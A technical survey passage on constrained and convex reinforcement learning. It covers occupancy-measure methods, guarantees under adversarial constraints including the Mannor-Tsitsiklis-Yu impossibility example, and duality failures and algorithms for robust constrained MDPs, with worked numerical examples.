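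Suppose an agent visits one of three rooms in each episode and wants to maximise the entropy of its visits. After ten rounds, the average visit frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.80. The entropy's gradient at these frequencies sets the rooms' rewards to 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, omitting a constant −1 that does not affect the choice. In round eleven, the policy player therefore always visits the third room, which has the highest reward. The average frequencies become 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18, and the entropy rises to 0.91, compared with a maximum of log 3, or about 1.10.

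The tangent plane also gives an upper bound on the best entropy, so the agent can check its progress without knowing the optimum. Here the bound equals the largest reward, and it falls from 2.30 to 1.70 in this step.

The distance to the optimum is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets, which is O(1/√K) after K rounds for standard choices of players. The guarantee covers the average occupancy measure, and therefore a mixture policy, but not the latest policy, which in the example visits only one room and has zero entropy. The theorem also requires bounded gradients. The entropy reward is infinite for a state-action pair the agent never visits, so implementations add a small constant inside the logarithm.

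Ordinary CMDPs are a special case. If f is the expected reward minus an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit, the cost player's choices all have the form r − λc, and the game becomes the Lagrangian game.

### Hidden convexity in policy gradient

Large problems require parameterized policies, and f is generally not concave in the parameters. Policy gradient can still reach the global optimum because f is concave in the occupancy measure, a property called hidden convexity. Suppose a small parameter change can move the occupancy measure from q to (1 − e)q + e q⋆, where q⋆ is optimal. By concavity, this closes at least a fraction e of the gap to the optimum. If f is smooth and the parameter change is at most proportional to e, a gradient step does at least as well, up to an error of order e². Policy gradient therefore cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum.

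Ying and colleagues use this argument for PDPG, which alternates gradient steps on the policy and the multiplier. With exact gradients, the average shortfall in the objective and the average excess over the limit both fall as T^(−1/3) after T updates, or as T^(−1/2) if f is strongly concave. Tightening the limit brings the average excess to zero without changing the rates. Since f is concave and g is convex, a mixture of the policies does at least as well as these averages, but any single policy may violate the constraint.

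Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove a guarantee for the last policy instead. Their method drops the multiplier and maximises

f(q) − β · max{ 0, g(q) − b }².

In the one-state entropy problem with limit 0.4, the maximiser exceeds the limit by 0.017 when β = 10 and by 0.002 when β = 100. Their theorem sets β to order 1/ε and requires Õ(1/ε⁶) simulated trajectories to produce a final policy whose expected loss of entropy and expected excess over the limit are both at most ε. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million trajectories, and a further factor of up to (SA + 1)³ multiplies this by up to about 130,000 with 10 states and 5 actions.

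The proof assumes that nearby occupancy measures correspond to nearby parameters. Wolf and colleagues verify this for tabular policies when every state has a positive starting probability, but not for neural networks. In a grid world, 92% of their method's policies from the last 1,000 training epochs exceeded the limit by at most 0.01, compared with 51% for PDPG, which kept oscillating.

They expect variance reduction to lower the number of trajectories needed, because it reuses earlier gradient estimates to reduce noise. Zhang and colleagues (2021) and Barakat and colleagues (2023) analysed such methods for concave utilities without constraints. Their global guarantees need extra conditions on the policy class; without those conditions, the theorems show only that the gradient becomes small.

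### Working with occupancy measures directly

For small problems, an algorithm can update q itself. Bai and colleagues extend their 2021 algorithm for linear CMDPs to concave objectives and convex constraints, using a generative model. The old gradient estimates would be biased for nonlinear functions, so the new version samples only the transitions and computes the gradients of f and g exactly. With L_f and L_g bounding how fast f and g change, the number of samples is

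Õ( m L_f² L_g² SA / ((1 − γ)²ζ²ε²) ).

The averaged q satisfies the flow equations only approximately, so it is not exactly the occupancy measure of any policy. The paper proves that the single stationary policy recovered from it is still within ε of the optimum and stays within the original limit, because the algorithm uses a tighter one. Both guarantees hold on average over the algorithm's samples, so a single run may still return a policy that exceeds the limit.

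Grontas and colleagues assume a known model, a linear objective and convex constraints. Their operator-splitting method handles the dynamics and the constraints in separate steps. Each iteration of the outer loop solves an MDP with a quadratic penalty for moving away from a reference point, projects a combination of the solution and the reference point onto the constraint set, and shifts the reference point by the difference between the solution and the projection. The iterates converge to a single optimal occupancy measure, and hence a single policy, but the theorem gives no convergence rate for the outer loop. If no policy satisfies the constraints, the iterates approach the occupancy measures closest to the constraint set.

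The method took about 10 seconds on problems with 5,000 states, dense transitions and a limit on the distance from a given occupancy measure. The conic solver SCS took 985 seconds and reached a slightly better objective value, while the commercial solver Gurobi ran out of memory.

### Concave utilities with linear features

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends the theory to large finite-horizon problems in which the agent must explore without a simulator. Its main setting is a bilinear MDP, where known features describe both the current state-action pair and the next state, and only the matrix linking these features is unknown. The occupancy measure then depends on the average features at the previous step, and the agent can estimate this average without listing all states.

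Collecting new data for every policy requires Õ(1/ε⁴) trajectories. Reusing old trajectories reduces this to Õ(1/ε²) but introduces an error from projecting each policy onto a simpler class. The Õ(1/ε²) rate also holds for linear MDPs. Each guarantee applies to a mixture policy.

These results include constraints only as penalties in the objective, so they do not bound the violation separately. They also require the gradient for each state-action pair to depend on visits to only a few pairs. This allows penalties on visits to individual states but not a general penalty on expected total cost, whose gradient depends on visits to all pairs.

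For entropy, the sample bound grows as 1/τ², where τ is the constant added inside the logarithm. Wolf and colleagues use a constant of ε/(4SA) to approximate the true entropy to within ε. A similar choice here would make the bound depend on the number of states again, which the features were meant to avoid.

The table omits constants, logarithms and problem size.

| Method | Requires | Rate | Excess over the limit | Guarantee covers |
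|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenchel game (Zahavy and colleagues) | a solver for ordinary MDPs | error 1/√K | not bounded separately | mixture |
| PDPG (Ying and colleagues) | exact gradients | error T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/3), or zero with a tighter limit | mixture |
| Quadratic penalty (Wolf and colleagues) | simulated trajectories | 1/ε⁶ trajectories | ε on average | single policy |
| Conservative primal-dual (Bai and colleagues) | generative model | 1/ε² samples | zero on average | single policy |
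| Operator splitting (Grontas and colleagues) | known model, linear objective | none proved | zero in the limit | single policy |
| Optimistic policy optimisation (Lin and colleagues) | known features | 1/ε² trajectories, plus projection error | penalties only | mixture |

### Expected visits and single runs

All these methods evaluate f at the expected visits, but someone who deploys a robot once cares about the visits in that run. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two objectives can favour different policies.

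Suppose an environment has three rooms and an episode lasts three steps. One policy picks a room at random and stays there, while another visits each room once. Both spend a third of their time in each room on average, so the entropy of their expected visits is 1.10. In a single run, the entropy is still 1.10 for the second policy but zero for the first. A mixture policy can also have lower entropy in a single run than in expectation, because it follows one of its component policies for the whole run.

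With linear objectives and constraints, the expected value over single runs equals the value at the expected visits. When the utility f is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected utility of a single run is at most the utility of the expected visits. For a convex constraint the inequality reverses, so a policy can satisfy the constraint on expected visits and still violate it in single runs. For example, suppose an expert divides its time equally among three rooms. A policy that picks one room uniformly at random and stays there matches the expert's expected visits exactly, but its squared distance from the expert is 0.67 in every run.

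When performance is a function f of the combined visits of n runs, optimising f for the expected visits instead can lose performance. Mutti and colleagues bound this loss by a quantity of order LH√(S/n), where L measures how fast f can change, H is the number of steps per run and S is the number of states. The full bound is loose, since with three states, six steps, L = 1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, it falls to 0.1 only after about two million runs. But the loss can be real in small exploration, investment and imitation problems, where the policy that was best for expected visits had a positive probability of a suboptimal run.

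Optimising for one run is much harder because the agent may have to remember where it has been. The earlier result that memory does not help holds only when the objective depends on expected visits alone. Adding the full history to the state gives an ordinary MDP, but with more than S^H states, or over 10 billion for 10 states and 10 steps. If a planner can solve this problem and f is linear in known features of the run, the agent can learn with regret of order √T.

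*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the difference can persist even in infinitely long runs, for both discounted and long-run average visits. With γ = 0.9, for instance, the first step makes up 10% of the discounted visits, so chance early in a run never averages out. Long-run averages have the same problem if the first move leads irreversibly to one of three rooms, because each run then visits only one of them.

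## What can be guaranteed when the constraints are chosen by an adversary?

If only the rewards change arbitrarily from episode to episode, an agent can keep regret and violation at order √T. If the costs also change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both growing more slowly than T when regret is measured against the best policy that satisfies the limit on average. Guarantees for this setting therefore use a weaker target or require that the costs change little.

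A guarantee against an adversary holds for every sequence of rewards or costs, without assuming that they are drawn from a probability distribution. The adversary need not be malicious and can simply be traffic or weather. The transition probabilities are fixed but unknown, and regret compares the agent's performance with that of a single policy chosen in hindsight. Under full feedback, the agent sees the whole reward or cost function after each episode, while under bandit feedback it sees only the values along its own path.

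### Adversarial rewards

*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2020) allows arbitrary rewards but assumes the costs are drawn from a fixed distribution. With full feedback, its primal-dual algorithm has regret and weak violation of Õ(HS√(AT)), where S is the total number of states across all steps. S-OPS and MA-OPS also handle adversarial rewards with random costs, and they have zero violation.

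Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) proved the first bounds for linear CMDPs with adversarial losses, of order T^(3/4), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* improved the bounds to order √T.

Adversarial rewards cause little difficulty because online learning methods can compete with every policy in a fixed set, whatever the rewards are. Random costs have fixed means, so the set of feasible policies stays the same and the agent only has to find it. Adversarial costs are harder to handle because they change which policies are feasible.

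### The impossibility theorem

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved the impossibility using an example with only one state and two actions. Their example, rescaled here so that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is 0.5, has two kinds of episode.

| | Calm episode | Rough episode |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action | reward 1, cost 0 | reward 1, cost 1 |
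| Safe action | reward 0.5, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 0 |

The agent must act before it knows which kind of episode it is in. If at most half of the episodes are rough, always taking the risky action has an average cost of at most 0.5, so it is the best feasible policy in hindsight and earns 1 per episode. If every episode is rough, the best feasible policy takes the risky action half of the time and earns 0.5 per episode.

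The adversary repeats two steps:

1. It plays rough episodes, at least one, until the risky action makes up at most 3/4 of the agent's actions since the start.
2. It plays the same number of calm episodes.

The next table follows an agent that takes the risky action unless its total cost so far exceeds 0.5 per episode.

| Episodes | Kind | Agent's actions | Reward lost so far compared with always risky |
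|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | rough | 1 risky, 1 safe | 1 |
| 3–4 | calm | 2 risky | 1 |
| 5–8 | rough | 3 risky, 1 safe | 2 |
| 9–12 | calm | 4 risky | 2 |
| 13–24 | rough | 8 risky, 4 safe | 6 |
| 25–36 | calm | 12 risky | 6 |

After each calm phase, exactly half of the episodes have been rough, so always taking the risky action would have been feasible. The agent's regret is 2 after 12 episodes and 6 after 36. The cycles continue, tripling in length, so regret keeps returning to T/6, although weak violation never exceeds 0.5.

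Other agents also fail. If an agent keeps its average cost close to 0.5 or below, every rough phase must end, because the agent could choose the risky action only about half the time in an endless one. When the rough phase ends, at least 1/4 of the agent's actions so far have been safe. The calm phase that follows at most doubles the number of episodes, so at least 1/8 of the actions have been safe when it ends. Each safe action loses at least 0.5, so regret is at least T/16. If an agent never lets its share of risky actions fall to 3/4, the rough phase never ends and the agent's violation is at least T/4.

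The agent cannot tell during a rough phase whether its caution is necessary, because that depends on episodes still to come.

Let r⋆(x) be the best feasible reward in hindsight when a share x of the episodes is rough. Mannor and colleagues also showed that, with one constraint, the most an agent can secure in the long run is the largest convex function that never exceeds r⋆. In the example, this function is 1 − x/2, so when half of the episodes are rough, the agent can secure 0.75 per episode but not 1. The simple rule in the table achieves this.

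The same result explains why adversarial rewards are easier. If the costs are fixed, the feasible policies do not depend on x, and each policy's average reward is linear in x. The best reward in hindsight is then a maximum of linear functions, which is already convex, so the agent can guarantee that full reward.

### Competing with a policy that is safe in every episode

One way around the theorem is to stop requiring the agent to match a policy that is safe only on average. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with the best policy that satisfies the limit in every episode. Such a policy is safe in any subset of the episodes, so the agent can imitate it at any time without building up violation.

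The OMDPD algorithm keeps a running total of its positive excess costs. This total never falls, and the penalty on further excess grows exponentially with it. Regret and strong violation are both Õ(√T). The algorithm doesn't require Slater's condition or a known safe policy, but it does need full feedback on the costs. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* proves the same rates for linear CMDPs when rewards and costs are both adversarial.

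The weaker comparison can make the target very low. In the example, a policy that is safe in every episode can take the risky action with probability at most 0.5. It earns 0.625 on average if half of the episodes are rough, less than the 0.75 that the agent can secure. Even one rough episode in a million restricts the comparison policy just as much.

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposed an intermediate target for online convex optimisation, a policy that meets the budget over every window of K rounds. With K = 1, the policy must meet the budget in every round, and with K = T, it must do so only on average over all T rounds.

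### Competing with a fraction of the optimum

Another way around the theorem is to drop the requirement that the agent match the full reward of the best policy. If OPT is the best average reward per episode, then

α-regret = α · T · OPT − (the agent's total reward), with α below 1.

An α-regret of order √T means that the agent secures a fraction α of the optimum in the long run, but its ordinary regret may still grow linearly with T.

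To guarantee such a fraction, the agent needs a policy with slack in every episode. Suppose the costs are shifted and scaled so that the limit is 0 and an episode's cost lies between −H and H, and that some policy keeps its cost at −ζ or below in every episode. Any other policy costs at most H, so the agent can mix the two and stay safe in every episode if it chooses the other policy with probability at most ζ/(H + ζ). At the largest allowed probability, the mixture earns at least this fraction of the other policy's reward. With H = 10 and ζ = 2.5, the fraction is one fifth.

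Slack alone does not remove the impossibility. In the example of Mannor and colleagues, the safe action has the largest possible slack in every episode, but the agent still cannot match the full optimum.

*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) first applied this idea to CMDPs. "Best of both worlds" means that one algorithm handles both random and adversarial constraints without being given the type. The paper's primal-dual method has weak violation of order √T/ζ² in both cases. With random constraints, regret has the same order. With adversarial constraints, the agent secures a fraction of order ζ/(H + ζ) of the constrained optimum.

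The agent does not need to know ζ. The multipliers stay bounded because the algorithms that choose the policy and the multipliers both have low regret over every interval of episodes. However, the proof requires ζ to be at least H√(20m)/T^(1/8), which is about 80% of the largest possible slack with one constraint and a million episodes. If ζ is smaller, the bounds for random constraints weaken to T^(3/4), and the theorem for adversarial constraints no longer applies.

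The first version needed full feedback and had to solve a convex program in every episode. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements and kept the same dependence on T. Its condition on ζ has 112 where the first version had 20, so it cannot hold before about 160 million episodes.

### WC-OPS

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, dispense with multipliers altogether. Their algorithm, WC-OPS, searches a set of policies that appear safe, and moves this set as its cost estimates change. It needs only bandit feedback, and the rewards may be adversarial. After each episode, it proceeds as follows:

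1. It adds up the excess costs observed so far, including those of the latest episode, and subtracts a threshold of order HS√(At). The result is a number Γ, which the algorithm keeps between 0 and a fixed maximum.
2. For each state-action pair it visited, it updates the estimated cost to (1 − β) × old estimate + β × new observation. The weight is β = (1 + Γ)/N, where N is the number of visits to the pair.
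3. It forms the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the limit under optimistic cost estimates and some plausible transition model.
4. It moves to a new occupancy measure in this set, one that has a low estimated loss and stays close to the previous one.

When Γ = 0, the estimate is the plain average of all observations. When violation rises above the threshold, Γ becomes positive and the estimate gives more weight to recent costs. Suppose a pair had a cost of −0.5 on its first 100 visits and has a cost of 0.5 from then on. The plain average takes 100 more visits to reach 0. With Γ = 19, each new observation has a weight of about 0.2, and the estimate becomes positive after four visits.

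With random constraints, violation stays below the threshold with high probability, so Γ remains 0 and the optimistic set always contains the best feasible policy. Regret is Õ(HS²√(AT)) and strong violation is Õ(HS√(AT)), where S again counts the states at all steps. Neither bound requires Slater's condition, because no multiplier has to stay below a multiple of 1/ζ. In simulations with random constraints, WC-OPS had about the same regret as the linear programming method of Efroni and colleagues and clearly less violation.

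With adversarial constraints, weak violation is Õ(HS√(AT)), again without Slater's condition. The theorem gives no bound on strong violation in this case. The α-regret is Õ(HS²√(AT)) with

α = ζ/(1 + ζ),

so ζ = 0.25 secures a fifth of the optimum. The optimum here is that of the best policy without any constraints, which is at least as high as the constrained optimum of the earlier algorithms.

In exchange, WC-OPS uses a stricter definition of ζ. Step costs lie between −1 and 1, and ζ is the largest margin below 0 that some policy keeps at every state-action pair it may visit, in every episode and for every constraint. A two-step policy with costs of −0.6 and 0.1 has a total margin of 0.5, but it has no slack under this definition because its second step costs more than 0. If every policy has such a step, the theorem guarantees no reward. Even with the largest possible value, ζ = 1, it guarantees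 only half of the optimal reward.

The stricter definition suits the way WC-OPS estimates costs. Its estimates for different state-action pairs may give most weight to different episodes, so they can include a high cost at one step without the low cost that offset it at another. But if a policy has a cost of at most −ζ at every pair in every episode, any weighted average of its observed costs is also at most −ζ. A mixture that follows this policy with probability 1/(1 + ζ) and any other policy with probability ζ/(1 + ζ) therefore always has an estimated cost of at most 0. The mixture stays in the search set, so the algorithm can compete with it.

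The constants are large. With 10 states at each of 10 steps, 5 actions, one constraint and δ = 0.05, the threshold for Γ stays above any possible violation for more than two billion episodes, so WC-OPS with the theorem's constants would not react to an adversary until then.

The table compares the targets in the example of Mannor and colleagues when half of the episodes are rough.

| Target | Average reward per episode |
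|---|---|
| Best fixed policy that is safe on average (unattainable) | 1 |
| Most that an agent can secure | 0.75 |
| Best fixed policy that is safe in every episode | 0.625 |
| Fraction secured by WC-OPS, with ζ = 1 | 0.5 |

### Limiting how much the costs change

The remaining way around the theorem is to limit how much the costs can change. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure the change by a corruption level C. They sum the distances between each episode's mean costs and a fixed cost function, chosen to make the sum as small as possible. They do the same for rewards, and C is the larger of the two sums.

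Under bandit feedback, the algorithm has Õ(√T + C) regret compared with the best policy that is safe on average, and its strong violation is also Õ(√T + C). If C is known, the algorithm widens its error bounds to account for it. If not, a master algorithm chooses among several copies that assume different values of C.

If one action's cost is off by one unit in 1,000 out of a million episodes, C is at most 1,000, which equals √T. In Mannor and colleagues' example, C is at least T/2 when half of the episodes are rough, so the bound is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

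C can be large even when the constraints change slowly. If one cost rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5 over a million episodes, C is about 50,000, because the cost is on average 0.05 away from its middle value. Other work adds up the changes between consecutive rounds, which *Bandits in Flux* (2026) calls temporal variation. The temporal variation in this example is only 0.2.

But the impossibility theorem still applies when temporal variation is low. In the run above, the adversary switches between rough and calm only 23 times in the first 700,000 episodes. Results based on variation therefore need a different comparison. Stradi and colleagues note that two 2023 papers, one by Ding and Lavaei and one by Honghao Wei and others, compare the agent with a changing policy that is safe in every episode. The 2023 bounds also grow faster with T and cover only weak violation.

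The corruption level in the 2024 paper includes changes in the rewards, so the bound is useless if the rewards are fully adversarial, even when the costs have fixed means. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness for bandits by using a corruption level C that counts only changes in the costs. With full feedback on the costs, regret and strong violation are both Õ(√T + C), provided that some strategy has slack in every round. The regret bound also multiplies C by 1/ζ.

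With bandit feedback on the costs, the agent may rarely try the actions that the best strategy uses, so a few corrupted observations can distort the cost estimates for those actions for a long time. The algorithm therefore starts by trying every action about T^β times, where the designer chooses β. If the same action has slack in every round, regret is Õ(√T + T^β + C·T^(1−β)) and strong violation is Õ(√T + T^β + C).

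With β = 1/2, the regret bound becomes useless once C reaches √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if there are a million rounds and C = 1,000, the regret bound is about a million and the violation bound is 3,000. Choosing β = 3/4 instead lowers the regret bound to about 64,000 but raises the violation bound to about 34,000. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret is unavoidable with bandit feedback.

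## Why does duality fail when the transition model is uncertain?

Duality fails because the transition model that minimizes a policy's reward may differ from the one that maximizes its cost. The reward minus the cost times its Lagrange multiplier is then no longer the value of a single MDP, so the earlier proof of strong duality no longer applies. Model uncertainty also makes it useful for a policy to remember past states and actions, and it can make even a feasible policy hard to find.

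### The robust problem

In earlier sections the transition probabilities were fixed, even if the agent had to learn them. A robot that trains in a simulator may face different probabilities in the real world. A robust CMDP therefore replaces the model P with a set 𝒫 of possible models. The problem is to

maximise min over P in 𝒫 of V_r(π, P)

subject to max over P in 𝒫 of V_c(π, P) ≤ b.

The first quantity is the policy's worst-case reward, and the second is its worst-case cost. A feasible policy satisfies the limit under every model in the set.

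Most of the theory assumes that 𝒫 is (s, a)-rectangular. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes this assumption as letting an adversary pick the worst transition probabilities for each state-action pair separately. Suppose a floor is equally slippery in every room, but nobody knows how slippery. A rectangular set also contains models in which one room is slippery and the next is dry, so it can make the agent more cautious than necessary.

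In return, an agent without constraints can still work backwards from the values of later states:

W(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over P of Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ].

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how rectangularity lets standard algorithms find optimal policies in this way. A limit on total cost rules out this calculation, as it does in an ordinary CMDP. The linear program for CMDPs doesn't help either, because the policy has a different occupancy measure under each model.

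### Where the duality proof breaks

With one constraint, the robust Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = min_P V_r(π, P) − λ ( max_P V_c(π, P) − b ).

The minimum expected return and the maximum expected cost may come from different transition models, so the Lagrangian is no longer the value of a single MDP with reward r − λc.

The earlier proof also averages two occupancy measures to show that the best reward v(b) is concave in the limit b. In a robust problem, the policy that produces the average under one transition model may not produce it under another.

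### A machine with a positive duality gap

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* uses an example with two states and two actions to prove that the gap can be positive. In the notation used here, the example describes a machine that is either running or resting. Each running step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and each resting step has neither. While the machine runs, the agent can let it continue or request a rest. A request succeeds with an unknown probability u between 0.25 and 0.75, and the machine always runs again after one step of rest.

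Let x be the probability that the agent requests a rest at each running step. With γ = 0.5, the discounted running time is 4/(2 + ux), which is both the total reward and the total cost. The reward is lowest at u = 0.75 and the cost is highest at u = 0.25. The table uses a limit of b = 17/9 ≈ 1.889.

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never request a rest | 2 | 2 |
| Always request a rest | 1.455 | 1.778 |
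| Request with probability 0.47 at each running step | 1.700 | 1.889 |
| Toss a fair coin once, then always or never request | 1.727 | 1.889 |

The best memoryless policy has x = 8/17 ≈ 0.47 and a worst-case reward of 1.7. The best reward for a limit b between 16/9 and 2 is b/(3 − b). This function is convex, so the duality proof cannot apply. For every multiplier, either x = 0 or x = 1 maximises the Lagrangian. The two tie at λ = 27/11, where the dual value is 1.727. The duality gap is therefore 3/110, or about 0.027.

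The paper reports a gap of 21/22, but for a limit that corresponds to b = 1. No policy can meet that limit, because even constant requests have a worst-case cost of 1.778. The formulas are correct for limits that some policy can meet, so the conclusion still holds.

Unlike in an ordinary CMDP, no Lagrange multiplier makes the optimal policy, x = 0.47, maximise the Lagrangian, so an algorithm that solves the penalised problem exactly at each step will never choose it.

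### A method without multipliers

The same paper's algorithm, RRPO, avoids multipliers. It keeps a record of the best worst-case reward so far and allows a tolerance δ. In each round it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and costs, then does one of three things:

1. If a worst-case cost exceeds its limit by more than δ, it updates the policy to lower that cost.
2. If all costs are acceptable but the reward is more than δ below the record, it updates the policy to raise the reward.
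3. Otherwise it stores the policy and resets the record to that policy's reward.

After T rounds, the expected loss of reward and the excess cost are both at most of order 1/√T + C, where C is the diameter of the uncertainty set. This diameter is the largest total variation distance between two models' next-state distributions for the same state-action pair. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability under that policy's worst model.

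The term C does not shrink with more rounds. The authors left it out of the first version of the paper and added it after reviewers' comments exposed an error in the proof. In the machine example C is 0.5, so the guarantee is weak there. The authors also concede that an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty should have an error of the same order in C, so the theorem does not show that robust training helps.

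The experiments do suggest some benefit. In a grid world where the agent trained on a dry floor, RRPO learned a longer route that stayed safe when the floor became slippery. The non-robust method that it extends learned the shortest route, which risked breaking the limit.

### Randomising once

The coin toss in the table reaches the dual value. No memoryless policy is equivalent to it, because the agent has to remember the result. To match the coin toss's running time, a memoryless policy would need x = 0.42 if u = 0.75 and x = 0.47 if u = 0.25, but the agent does not know u.

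Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition if the agent may use a mixture of deterministic policies. They define a mixture's worst-case value as the average of its policies' worst-case values, which makes both reward and cost linear in the mixing probabilities.

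This restores duality but leaves a hard subproblem. For each multiplier, the agent must find the policy that maximizes worst-case reward minus worst-case cost weighted by the multiplier. Choosing the best action in each state solves the corresponding problem in robust MDPs and in CMDPs, but Zhang and colleagues show that it fails in general when the two are combined. They give an efficient method for R-contamination sets, in which the next state follows a known model with probability 1 − R and the adversary chooses it otherwise.

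### When memory helps

In an ordinary CMDP, some memoryless policy is always optimal. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that this is false for robust CMDPs, even with rectangular uncertainty sets.

In their example, restated with costs, the agent first moves at random onto a busy road, which gives reward 1 and cost 1, or a quiet road, which gives neither. Both roads lead to the same junction, where the agent chooses between a risky action, which gives reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action, which gives neither. The expected total cost must be at most 1. The only unknown is the probability of the busy road, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

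An agent that remembers its road can play safe after the busy road and take the risk after the quiet one. Its reward and cost are then exactly 1 in every run and under every model. (The printed proof has these two choices the wrong way round.)

A memoryless agent takes the risk with the same probability p after either road. Its worst-case cost is 0.6 + p, so p can be at most 0.4, and its worst-case reward is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the agent knew that both roads were equally likely, it could set p = 0.5 and earn 1 without memory.

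Ganguly and Ghosh describe this uncertainty as a radius of 0.2. Under their own definition of total variation distance, that radius allows probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, and the best reward a memoryless policy can achieve falls to 0.6.

### Tracking the remaining budget

Ganguly and Ghosh give the agent the memory it needs by adding the remaining budget to the state, as in the methods for constraints on every run. Their algorithm, RCVI, samples every state-action pair equally often from a simulator and builds an uncertainty set around the estimated model. It then works backwards through the steps, solving a small linear program for each state and remaining budget. This program finds the action probabilities that maximise worst-case reward while keeping worst-case expected cost within the remaining budget, plus a small allowance for estimation errors. If no action qualifies, the algorithm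 ignores the budget and maximises reward.

For sets based on total variation distance, the theorem states that

Õ( SAH⁵ / ε² )

samples are enough for a policy that loses at most ε of reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε. With 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10 and ε = 1, this is 5 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

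However, staying within the remaining budget from every state is stricter than the original constraint, which limits only the average over all runs. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to state G or state B, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. In both states, a risky action costs 1 and a safe action costs 0. The risky action's reward is 1 in G and 0.5 in B. The best policy takes the risky action only in G, so its expected cost and expected reward are both 0.5. RCVI has a remaining budget of 0.5 in both states, so it takes the risky action half of the time in each, and its expected reward is only 0.375.

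The stricter rule can also lead to violations. Suppose the safe action costs 0.4 in G and 0.6 in B. Always taking the safe action has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, so the original problem is feasible. But in B even the safe action exceeds the remaining budget, so RCVI maximises reward there and takes the risky action. RCVI's expected cost is then at least (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. The agent reaches B half of the time, although Ganguly and Ghosh say that it reaches such states with negligible probability.

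Both examples work even when the model is known. The sample bound can therefore hold only for the stricter problem, and only if the agent can stay within its remaining budget from every state it reaches.

### Gradients that cancel

Policy gradient methods can get stuck at a poor policy even without a duality gap. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models, where one determines the worst-case objective and the other determines the worst-case constraint cost. Changing the policy improves the objective under the first model but raises the constraint cost under the second. At one policy these effects cancel, so the gradient of the Lagrangian gives no direction of improvement, although a distant policy is much better. The Lagrangian at the first policy is worse than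 its best value by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), or about 1.7 at γ = 0.9. This can happen even at the optimal multiplier.

To avoid adding the two gradients, the paper used the epigraph form of the problem. The designer picks a target reward y and looks for the policy that minimises

max{ y − worst-case reward, worst-case cost − b }.

If the minimum is zero or less, some feasible policy reaches the target y, so the designer can raise y. Otherwise the designer lowers it. Repeatedly halving the range of possible targets finds the best one. Each policy update uses the gradient of whichever term is larger, so it never adds the reward and cost gradients.

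The paper presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a robust CMDP, using Õ(1/ε⁴) evaluations of worst-case values. The guarantee relied on a theorem that policy gradient cannot get stuck while minimising the larger term.

### The erratum

That theorem is false, and the authors have withdrawn it and the main result in an erratum. The error concerns policies for which several models tie for the worst case. Each model then has its own gradient, and a weighted average of these gradients can be zero even if none of them is. For example, slopes of −1 and 1 average to 0, although each has size 1. The proof treated the smallest size of a slope and the smallest size of an average as equal. Gradients can therefore still cancel when models tie, which the epigraph form was meant to prevent. The erratum leaves the result about the Lagrangian's gradients in place.

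*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two models. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always taking the first has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient descent with small steps stays close to it. The example has no constraint, but its set of models is not rectangular.

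### What exactly is NP-hard?

The 2026 paper also proves that deciding whether a robust CMDP has a feasible policy is NP-hard, even if the set of models is finite and (s, a)-rectangular. The result applies to memoryless policies, including randomised ones, and to problems whose number of constraints can grow.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a formula is satisfied. A clause might read "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In the robust CMDP, the adversary picks a clause, and the agent goes to one of the clause's three variables and sets it to true or false. Each clause has its own constraint, which the agent meets only if its choice satisfies that clause.

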